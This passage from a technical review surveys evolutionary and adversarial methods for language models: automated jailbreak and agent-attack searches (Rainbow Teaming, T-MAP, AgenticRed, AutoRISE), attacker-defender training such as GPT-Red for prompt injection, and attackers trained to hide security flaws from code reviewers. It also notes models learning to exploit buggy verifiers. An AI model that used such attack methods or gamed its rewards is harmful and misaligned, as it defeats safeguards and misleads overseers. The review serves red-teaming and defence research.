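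Because the weights change at every step, a prompt's accuracy today is not comparable with another prompt's accuracy last week. E-SPL therefore treats each step as a tournament and gives every prompt a skill rating $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, much as Capture the Flag used Elo ratings. It draws prompts for the next step with probability

$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\mu_i + \lambda\sigma_i}{T}\right)$$

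where $\lambda$ sets the bonus for uncertainty and $T$ how strongly the draw favours high scores. The prompt that wins a step gets a mutated child. A frozen copy of the model writes the changes, which worked better than using the model in training.

On AIME 2025, E-SPL scored 60.6%, against 56.3% for reinforcement learning alone, a difference of little more than one problem in 30. The gain was larger when the model trained on AIME problems and was tested on harder ones, from 38.8% to 45.1%. This gain held across random seeds, and E-SPL also beat a reinforcement learning run with the same amount of compute. The evolved prompts contain some mathematical rules that are not always true, but people can read and correct these rules, unlike the model's weights.

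Neither method copies trained weights between competing models. Xu and colleagues point out that PBT could mutate each language model's harness along with its training settings, but their experiments focus on the settings.

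## Evolutionary search for failures in language models and agents

The searches in the last section become automated red teaming when they reward failures instead of successes. The usual goal is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Most of the methods below use a population, selection and mutation, but none copies trained weights between members as PBT does.

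Unlike a developer looking for a good harness, who needs only one, a red team needs to find many different failures, because developers can repair only the failures they know about.

### Why one ranking finds one failure

Suppose a search ranks 100 prompts by how harmful the model's answers are, and one prompt scores far above the rest. Small changes to a prompt usually have little effect on its score, so after a round of selection and mutation, variants of the winner fill the top of the ranking. After a few more rounds, every prompt may descend from it, just as the final networks in the 2017 family trees descended from a single network.

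The attack success rate doesn't measure how many distinct weaknesses a search has found. A hundred rewordings of one successful prompt can have a 100% success rate, even though a single fix might stop them all.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, write that search algorithms generally converge too early, even when designers add measures to preserve diversity. Their alternative, MAP-Elites, is the standard algorithm for quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall.

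### One winner per cell

The user of MAP-Elites first chooses a few descriptors, which are properties that distinguish one kind of candidate from another. For a robot these might be height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges or categories gives a grid. If $f(x)$ is the score of candidate $x$ and $b(x)$ is its cell, the algorithm looks for the best candidate in every cell $z$:

$$A(z) = \arg\max_{x \,:\, b(x) = z} f(x)$$

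It fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored candidate at random and mutate a copy of it.
2. Measure the copy's score and work out which cell it belongs to.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the candidate already there. Otherwise discard it.

Here is an invented example with eight prompts, two kinds of harm and two styles:

| Prompt | Harm | Style | Score |
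|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | Role play | 0.90 |
| B | Fraud | Role play | 0.88 |
| C | Fraud | Role play | 0.85 |
| D | Fraud | Role play | 0.80 |
| E | Fraud | Misspelling | 0.60 |
| F | Privacy | Role play | 0.50 |
| G | Privacy | Role play | 0.40 |
| H | Privacy | Misspelling | 0.20 |

Truncation selection that replaces the bottom half keeps A, B, C and D, which are all fraud prompts with role play. MAP-Elites keeps one prompt per cell:

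| | Role play | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A (0.90) | E (0.60) |
| Privacy | F (0.50) | H (0.20) |

If a score of 0.5 counts as a successful attack, truncation has a success rate of 100% and MAP-Elites only 75%. But MAP-Elites found three kinds of failure, while truncation found one.

The difference grows in the next round. Say a mutation of F produces a misspelled privacy prompt that scores 0.55. In MAP-Elites, it competes only with H and replaces it. Truncation has already removed F, and a prompt scoring 0.55 would rank below D anyway. Mouret and Clune argue that a good candidate for one cell often comes from mutating a candidate in a distant cell, so searching all the cells together can work better than searching each one separately.

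Like MAP-Elites, GEPA, from the last section, protects specialists, but it identifies them by the tasks on which they score highest. In MAP-Elites, someone must choose the descriptors beforehand. A cell can stay empty because no such candidate exists or because the search failed to find one, and the grid alone does not show which.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity search to finding jailbreaks. Its main grid had ten risk categories, such as self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play. For each new prompt, the program samples a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell's category and style, and the target model answers it. Another language model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell,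 and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer.

The judge compares two answers instead of grading one because grades have a maximum. Once a prompt earns the maximum grade, the search cannot detect a better prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues also expected comparisons to be harder to game.

Rainbow Teaming assigns each new prompt to the cell that the rewriting model was instructed to target, whereas the original MAP-Elites measures each new solution to determine its cell. A filled grid may therefore contain less variety than its labels suggest. To limit this, the program discards any prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without the filter, the success rate against one Llama 2 model rose from 92% to 99%, but the search started to reuse the same effective prompts in many cells, and self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

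After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. On Llama 2, a simpler search that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse, as did one that mutated prompts only within their own cells, so reusing stored prompts and moving between cells both helped.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the Llama 2 model to refuse prompts from 12 of these archives. On prompts from three held-out archives, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate was 39%. The training helped a lot, but the held-out test greatly overstated its effect, because those prompts came from searches against the old model and could not show which weaknesses remained in the new one.

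A full grid also covers only the kinds of failure its designers thought of. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a 5 × 5 grid does not cover the space of natural-language inputs, and that a worst-case guarantee would need a way to measure how far any possible attack is from a tested one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of raw text. This narrows the search but lets defenders sort the failures by strategy.

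### Agents that act

An agent with tools can fail by sending a message or changing a file, not only by writing harmful text as a chatbot might. However, an agent that agrees to do harm may still do none if its tool calls fail. *T-MAP* (March 2026) adapts the grid search to such agents, using a grid of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. Its main target was GPT-5-mini in five sandboxed environments, where it could run code, use Slack or Gmail, browse the web, or manage files.

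The search uses the agent's trajectory, which records its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Before each mutation, a language model compares the trajectory of a successful prompt from one cell with that of the current prompt in the destination cell, and notes why the first worked and the second fell short. The program also counts how often each transition from one tool to the next has succeeded, so that new prompts can steer the agent towards sequences of actions it can complete.

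A judge sorts each attempt into four levels: refused, stopped by an error, partly carried out or fully carried out. The table gives the share of attempts at the lowest and highest levels, averaged over the five environments:

| Method | How it produces prompts | Refused | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One attempt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Multi-trial | Repeated independent attempts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
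| Iterative refinement | Revises a cell's prompt using its own trajectory | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Standard evolution | Mutates prompts from other cells, as in Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | Adds the trajectory notes and the tool counts | 12.5% | 57.8% |

These percentages describe the best prompt in each cell, so 57.8% means about 37 of the 64 cells, not 57.8% of all the prompts tried. T-MAP tested 300 prompts per environment, fewer than five per cell on average. The comparison with standard evolution is the most informative because both methods mutate stored prompts and test the same number of prompts. However, T-MAP makes extra model calls to analyse each trajectory, so the two methods do not use equal compute.

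The gain varied by environment. T-MAP reached 84.4% with files, against 71.9% for standard evolution, and 37.5% with the web browser, against 3.1%. In a separate test, removing the tool counts reduced the share of attacks carried out from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share that ended in errors. Removing the trajectory notes reduced the share carried out to 49.8% and led to more refusals.

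A search could fill many cells with differently worded requests for the same actions, so *T-MAP* also counts distinct successful sequences of tool calls. It found 21.8 per environment, compared with 12.8 for standard evolution. The sandboxes lacked many protections that real deployments have, such as permission checks and requests for user confirmation, so the success rates may not carry over.

### Searching for the red-teaming program

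*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) searches for the red-teaming procedure itself, whereas Rainbow Teaming and T-MAP use a procedure designed by people to search for prompts. It extends Meta Agent Search with stronger selection. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several red-teaming programs, and only the one that does best on a short test is fully evaluated and added to the archive. The programs can query the target model and the judge, and consult a memory of prompts that have already failed.

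On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the discovered programs succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B, 98% to Llama-3-8B and 100% to Qwen3-8B. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 60%, 88% and 83%. The search took at most six generations, but it started from two programs made by people. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one, progress stopped after the second generation.

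The archive did not prevent mode collapse, the narrowing of a learner's output to a few similar strategies. In one ten-generation run, two techniques appeared in every generation's program and a third appeared in eight. Yuan and colleagues think this happens because the designing model learned from the existing red-teaming literature. When they rewarded programs for successful prompts that differed in meaning from earlier ones, the variety of successful prompts kept growing.

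Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, do without a population. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits a single red-teaming program, tests it for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. This is a single lineage with greedy selection. Diversity enters through the score:

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + m)$$

Here $r$ is the attack success rate, $d$ is the average difference in meaning between prompts, $n$ is the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles, $c$ is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and $m$ is the share of target models with at least one success. A program can still improve its score by raising $r$ by 0.02 while lowering $d$ by 0.10, since $0.6 \times 0.02$ is larger than $0.1 \times 0.10$.

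Gautam and colleagues compared three levels of freedom for an agent tested against GPT-4.1. Over the last 13 of 30 cycles, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. This supports searching over code, but the comparison covered only one target model.

### Do separate species help?

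A search can group similar prompts into species as it runs, rather than fixing a grid in advance, and choose parents within those groups. Waymo's niches in PBT worked in a similar way. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared four ways of forming species with a search that didn't use species.

They measured similarity either by embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, or by entailment, a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. A prompt could then join a species by being close to its best member, or by being linked to the species through a chain of similar prompts. The target was a small Llama model, and the fitness was the score that OpenAI's moderation tool gave its answers. Each method had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations:

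| Similarity | Membership | Median number of species | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Near the best member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Through a chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Near the best member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | Through a chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

All four methods had a higher median than the search without species. However, entailment with chains put nearly all its grouped prompts into one species and still tied for the best fitness, so protecting separate lineages cannot explain its result. The advantage of chains over best members is also uncertain. With embeddings, the estimated difference was 0.05 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22), and the interval for entailment also included zero.

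The top prompts became less diverse over time in every version, but species affected which topics survived. The highest-scoring species formed by embeddings and chains covered 20 topics, with hardly any repetition. With entailment and chains, 70 ungrouped prompts in the same score range covered only seven topics, and 34 of the prompts came from one starting prompt. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of species does not measure diversity and recommend reporting topic coverage separately.

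### When the judge is the fitness function

In nearly all these searches, an automatic judge determines what counts as a failure, so the search may find harmless answers that the judge mislabels as harmful, instead of answers that are harmful.

Yuan and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of human annotators on 200 answers. They report a precision of 0.91 (the share of the judge's successes that people also counted as successes), a recall of 0.93 (the share of real successes that the judge found) and a specificity of 0.75 (the share of real failures that it rejected). These rates correspond to the following counts:

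| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 138 | 10 |
| People: failure | 13 | 39 |

The judge counted 13 of the 52 failed attacks as successes, although its total of 151 successes was close to the human count of 148. With so few failed attacks, the true rate of this error could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 38%.

The precision of 0.91 holds only for a sample in which most attacks worked. If a share $s$ of attempts really succeed, and the judge's error rates stay the same, then the share of accepted attempts that are real is

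$$\frac{0.93\,s}{0.93\,s + 0.25\,(1 - s)}$$

| Attempts that really succeed | Accepted attempts that are real |
|---|---|
| 74% (as in the sample) | 91% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% |

So the same judge is much less reliable when the target model is hard to attack. The table is probably too pessimistic about plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But selection makes wrong acceptances more common, because a search keeps the attempts that the judge wrongly accepts and builds on them.

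Retrying makes this worse, because the programs in AgenticRed can stop as soon as the judge accepts an answer. If the judge wrongly accepts one failed attempt in four, a program that makes ten failed attempts has a 94% chance of at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. The real success rate could then be much lower than a reported rate near 100%. Yuan and colleagues also scored the answers with a different judge, StrongREJECT, and their programs remained well ahead of earlier methods. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but it does not confirm the figures of 96% to 100%.

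In other work, measured success depended heavily on the choice of judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts on a standard list of harmful requests, one judge counted 66 successes and another counted eight. In their cybersecurity test, an automatic judge labeled every stored prompt a success, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%, depending on the model. Gautam and colleagues checked three judges voting together against 1,100 human labels. Under the original instructions, the judges confused discussing a harmful topic with giving harmful help. New instructions raised average precision from 66.5% to 91.3%, while recall fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

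The scoring rule can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a harmful answer that does not address the request scores 0.7, which is enough to count as a success. The levels assigned by T-MAP's judge had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on 96 attempts. This suggests that the judge ranks attempts well, but the correlation does not show how many of the attacks it labels as fully carried out really were.

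Some failures can be identified without a judge. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had one agent negotiate to buy coffee beans from another. The seller valued each bean at $4, so any sale below that price was a loss. They generated about 30,000 negotiating strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, so the variety came from the articles rather than from evolution. The seller lost money in 0.5% of negotiations when it ran on GPT-5 and in 17.1% when it ran on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Many kinds of harm have no measure as simple and hard to dispute as a price.

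### What transfer to other models shows

If prompts found on one model also work on another, the weakness is probably not a peculiarity of the first model. Gautam and colleagues tested 200 successful prompts from one AutoRISE run on 11 models. The search had never used five of them, and on those five it beat the strongest baseline, a collection called JBDistill-Bench, by 17 points on average:

| Model not used in the search | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench |
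|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% |

Much of the lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to GPT-4.1, a model the search used. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the lead shrinks to 8.5 points. A second run, which attacked two better-defended models, produced prompts that worked more evenly across model families but succeeded only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2. The same prompt can also succeed on one try and fail on the next. When Gautam and colleagues repeated prompts from this run on two of the best-defended models, the replay rates were only about 29% and 43%.

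Yuan and colleagues report 88% on GPT-5.2, but they transferred a program rather than a fixed list of prompts. Because the program can query the new model and revise its attempts, this result shows that the search procedure generalises, but not that GPT-5.2 shares a particular weakness with the small models on which the program evolved. The two papers also used different requests and judges. If the same judge scores the old and new models, it can wrongly count the same kinds of attempts as successes on both, alongside the real successes.

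A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. Samvelyan and colleagues moved whole archives between models, with four tries per prompt:

| Search ran against | Success on Llama 2-chat 7B | Success on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 96% |

Llama 2 resisted 99% of the Mistral prompts, but a search aimed at Llama 2 itself succeeded in nearly every cell.

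## Training attackers and defenders together

Samvelyan and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse the attacks found by one search can still be vulnerable to attacks found by a new search. One response is to keep the attacker searching while the defender trains. In most of the methods below, the attacker and defender are both language models, and reinforcement learning updates the weights of both.

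### Who earns a reward for what

A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless, so its reward must also depend on useful work. Take an assistant that summarises a user's email, and suppose one message contains instructions planted by an attacker. This is a prompt injection, text that tries to make a model follow instructions from somebody with no authority to give them. The table simplifies the rewards that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used at OpenAI:

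| What happens | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignores the planted text and writes the summary | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant obeys the planted text | 1 | 0 |
| The assistant ignores the planted text but writes no summary | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the rewards are not exact opposites. If the attacker earned a point whenever the defender failed, it could win by making the task impossible, much like a car that causes an unavoidable crash. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), however, uses opposite rewards. Its defender's reward combines safety and usefulness, and its attacker receives the negative of the average, so the attacker can gain when the defender simply fails a task.

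An attacker may also cheat by changing things a real attacker could not reach, such as the user's instructions. Wallace and colleagues let the attacker edit only one tool result or a few unprotected files. Programs and language models check each attack against the rules, and an invalid attack earns zero. For jailbreaks, these checks also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

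Attackers often start out too weak to learn anything. Many of these methods have the attacker try the same goal $G$ times and compare the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. With 16 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, this happens 85% of the time. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses the problem by training one attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust models. The choice of intermediate models was critical.

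### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to attack and defend. They call the method Self-RedTeam. (Others, such as *MAGIC* (2026) and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), use two separate models.)

The attacker receives a seed prompt, which is harmful half the time. It disguises harmful seeds as innocent requests and makes harmless ones look dangerous. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A classifier then judges whether the prompt and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same amount. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the seed's intent, so that it cannot win by turning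 harmless seeds into harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium of a simpler version of this game, in which a harmful answer scores below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. If some prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender could then score higher by refusing, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The proof covers only what the reward model counts as harmful and does not show that training reaches the equilibrium instead of cycling.

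They tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-14B. Defender-only training used a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve answer quality.

| Measure | Original | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest (disguised prompts) | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
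| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, HarmBench (disguised prompts) | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack sets, but the model refused slightly more harmless prompts. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play reduced attack success further, but the model's win rate in a general test of answer quality fell from 37% to 21%. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training because the model had to write the attacks.

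Liu and colleagues report an average relative fall in attack success of 36.43% across 11 benchmarks, compared with the original models. The changes they list for the 14B model average 36.4%, but only six of the 11 measures are attack success rates, and those six fell by 64% on average. Of the other five, three are refusal rates that started at 89% or higher and so had little room to rise, and two measure how often the model answers harmless prompts.

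The reported 17.33% advantage over defender-only training is less convincing because more than half of it seems to come from one benchmark, where a drop in attack success from 0.3% to zero counts as a 100% improvement.

The trained models also resisted three automated attack methods better than the originals did. But the method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the 14B model 66% of the time, down from 76% before training.

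### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI built to test its own models and to produce training data for them. It concentrates on prompt injections, though its training also included some jailbreaks. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, such as a coding or web-browsing job, and a defender from the pool.
2. Choose where the attack will go, for example in one search result, and what it should achieve.
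3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them. Only the final version counts.
4. Check that the final attack follows the rules. If it does not, the attacker gets zero.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Score the attacker on its goal and the defender on its task.
7. Update both with reinforcement learning.

The third step gives the attacker its own harness, so it can write programs that generate variants of an attack, send them to the defender and read the responses. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over many queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

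The tasks come mostly from OpenAI's ordinary training for useful work, which provides a wide range of realistic situations without anyone having to design each one. The pool includes past models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

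They also ran smaller experiments to see whether learning attackers were worth the extra training. Defenders became more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts. Later versions of the learning attacker were also better at beating nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. This suggests that the attacker was improving overall, because one that was only cycling through the same strategies would have lost its ability to beat older defenders.

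In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 successfully more often than the human competitors did. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could test drafts, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from the harness. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

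### One defender or several

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. An invented example shows why a pool could help. Suppose one defender is weak against strategy A and another against strategy B:

| Attacker | Success against defender 1 | Success against defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
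| Always uses B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Tests the defender, then chooses | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An attacker that meets only defender 1 has no reason to learn B. With both defenders in the pool, it gains by learning both strategies and finding out which one to use. But if a third strategy beat both defenders 95% of the time, the attacker would do best by using only that one. The pool must therefore contain defenders with different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues found that models robust to different types of attack were especially useful. RAP, the robot-control method, had less to gain from a population because all its adversaries faced the same agent.

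Wallace and colleagues then trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and tested the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. Attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacker had learned to adapt its strategy to its opponent.

This is plausible, but some attacks would fail to transfer even if the attacker used only one strategy. An attack just strong enough to beat a weak defender will fail against a robust one. It would be better evidence if attacks that beat defender 1 failed against defender 2 and vice versa. The experiment also had no matched run with a single defender, so it does not measure how much of the variety came from the pool.

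A single defender that keeps learning can also make an attacker vary its strategies. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. *Active Attacks* (2025) gets a similar effect by periodically retraining the target on the attacks found so far, so that old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. This added only 6% to the computation.

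But a learning defender does not always prevent collapse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-weight attacker and a smaller defender together in three separate runs. He measured variety by converting attacks into embeddings and averaging the distances between attacks with the same goal:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{average distance after training}}{\text{average distance before training}}$$

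After 12 rounds, retention was between 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. The first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks also became longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was only 28% to 32%.

The range of strategy types narrowed less consistently. By the end of one run, a single family of strategies produced 79% of the successful attacks, while in another the largest family produced 32%. Tava did no runs with a fixed defender or with several defenders, so his results do not show whether a pool of defenders would have prevented the loss of variety. They are also compatible with Liu and colleagues' comparison, since an attacker can lose variety during self-play and still keep more of it than one trained against a fixed target.

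A pool can also include a stronger opponent. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training against GPT-4.1, a relatively strong model, produced attacks that worked better against unseen models. This suggests that the choice of models in a pool matters as well as their number.

### What GPT-5.6's results show

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks as part of the training of GPT-5.6, then tested the model in several ways:

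| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks the model in the competition's scenarios, which were held out from training | Attack success below 4% |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, task sets and a whole domain held out from training | Between just over 50% and 89% of attacks resisted |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | All resisted, after correcting one grading error |
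| One hard category of direct prompt injection | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first result is impressive because GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 itself. The human-written attacks are a weaker test, since nobody adapted them to the new model. The second row shows that robustness was far from complete, although Wallace and colleagues say ambiguous tasks and grading errors kept some scores below 100%.

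OpenAI tested its own model, largely with its own attacker. An attacker from another laboratory might target different weaknesses. GPT-Red could revise individual attacks during the test, but OpenAI did not train its weights further against GPT-5.6 in the reported exercise. A harder test, like the repeated attacks on KataGo, would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and report how much compute that took.

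The results also do not isolate the benefit of GPT-Red, because OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2 and its models changed in many other ways between versions. A version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would be a better comparison. The test was harder than real use in one respect, because it left out the protections OpenAI puts around its models.

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) shows how easily such scores can mislead. It sets attackers against filters that protect a separate target model, but does not train any of them. The same attacker and filter produced a success rate of 0% with one target and 70% with another. In one run of 30 rounds, a very simple filter appeared to have a perfect record, but it had blocked nothing, because the target had refused all 30 attacks by itself. Training the filter on that score would reward it for the target's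 refusals.

### Attackers that copy one another

Training against a pool of opponents counts as PBT only if learners copy one another and change their settings. GPT-Red is one attacker facing many defenders, so it has no other attacker to copy, and Wallace and colleagues describe no copying between defenders. In this respect it resembles the final version of AlphaStar's league. Liu and colleagues say a 2025 prompt-injection defence used "population-based training", but they do not say whether its attackers copied one another.

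*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published case, a method for code security that trains four attackers and four defenders. Each is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared, frozen language model. An attacker edits a program to complete a development task while hiding a known type of security flaw, and the defenders review the edit. The attacker earns no reward unless the edited program runs, passes its tests, completes the task and contains the flaw. Running a prepared exploit in an isolated copy of the program confirms that the flaw is real, so the attacker cannot win by fooling a judge.

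Every 50 rounds, the method replaces the adapter with the lowest fitness with either a copy of another adapter with random changes to its weights or a mixture of two surviving adapters. Fitness combines an adapter's Elo results with how much its strategy differs from its nearest peer's. Pahwa and colleagues trace this procedure to PBT. It keeps PBT's exploit step, at least when it copies one adapter, but it randomly changes the weights rather than hyperparameters such as the learning rate. *PopuLoRA (2026)* also evolves populations of adapters, but not for security.

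The population also helps with assigning credit. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so a high reward may say little about an attacker's skill. Pahwa and colleagues therefore give two attackers the same task and the same opponents, and subtract each one's reward from the other's:

$$A_1 = R_1 - R_2, \qquad A_2 = R_2 - R_1$$

If both do well because the task is easy, neither gets much credit. Defenders learn in the same way.

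The next table gives results for code review and a second experiment on jailbreaks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed edits a defender catches and the share of clean edits it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. All three adversarial versions had the same training budget.

| Training | Code review: balanced accuracy on unseen programs | Jailbreaks: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 59.3% | 9.2% |
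| One attacker and one defender | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Four of each, ordinary credit | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| Four of each, credit relative to a peer | 64.8% | 4.6% |

In code review, training a population instead of one pair added 1.1 points, and the new way of assigning credit added another 2.3. For jailbreaks, using a population made a larger difference than changing how credit was assigned.

Pahwa and colleagues also tested the method without replacing weak adapters or rewarding diversity in the fitness score. Accuracy in code review fell by 1.2 points, and the strategies covered 3.2 of six types of variation instead of 5.4. This supports the claim that evolving the population preserves variety, but because the test removed both parts at once, the loss of the diversity reward could account for much of the effect.

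## Population-based training of language models

The code-security method used copying and mutation mainly to keep the attackers varied, whereas PBT was originally meant to produce a better network by the end of a training run. PBT has seen little use in language models, according to Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. It seems well suited to them, because their training has many settings whose best values can change along the way. Xu and colleagues' method, Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT), is one of the first systematic tests of this use.

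### Rewards from a checking program

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers make it useful through further training, called post-training. One common form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's work. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reasoning models behind the large gains since late 2024 rely heavily on RLVR, alongside training on human preferences.

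A training step has three parts:

1. The model makes several attempts at each of a batch of problems.
2. A checking program, the verifier, scores every attempt. It might compare a number with the known answer or run a program against a set of tests.
3. Gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In symbols, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(c, x)\big]$$

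where $c$ is a problem, $x$ the model's attempt and $R$ the verifier's score. PBPT judges each of the $G$ attempts at a problem against the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$ and each wrong one gets $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$.

A verifier can have bugs, and models will learn to exploit them during training. Before their experiments, Xu and colleagues repaired Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. About half the boards in one sliding puzzle were unsolvable by mistake, so a model that always answered "no solution" earned about half the score. The verifier for magic squares rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers. PBT could make such bugs more harmful, because one member that finds an exploit gets a high score and the others then copy it.

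### Why PBT came late to language models

Each PBPT learner used four NVIDIA B200 GPUs for at least 66 hours, although it trained only an adapter on a fairly small model. A population of 40, the size used on DeepMind Lab in 2017, would use 160 GPUs.

Settings also change how long a step takes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that four attempts per problem worked better than two and that eight added little, while each increase made a step require more computation. Suppose one member makes four attempts per problem and takes 5 minutes per step, while another makes 16 and takes 20 minutes. After ten hours, the first has taken 120 steps and the second 30. Comparing them at equal steps ignores that the second member's steps take four times as long, and comparing their latest checkpoints favours whichever member has had more machine time.

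Runs can also collapse for no visible reason. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Gemma 4 model whose training accuracy fell to zero. When the researchers repeated the run with the same random seeds, it did not collapse. A low score is therefore weak evidence of bad settings. But collapse is also a reason to use PBT, since a collapsed learner can copy a healthy one.

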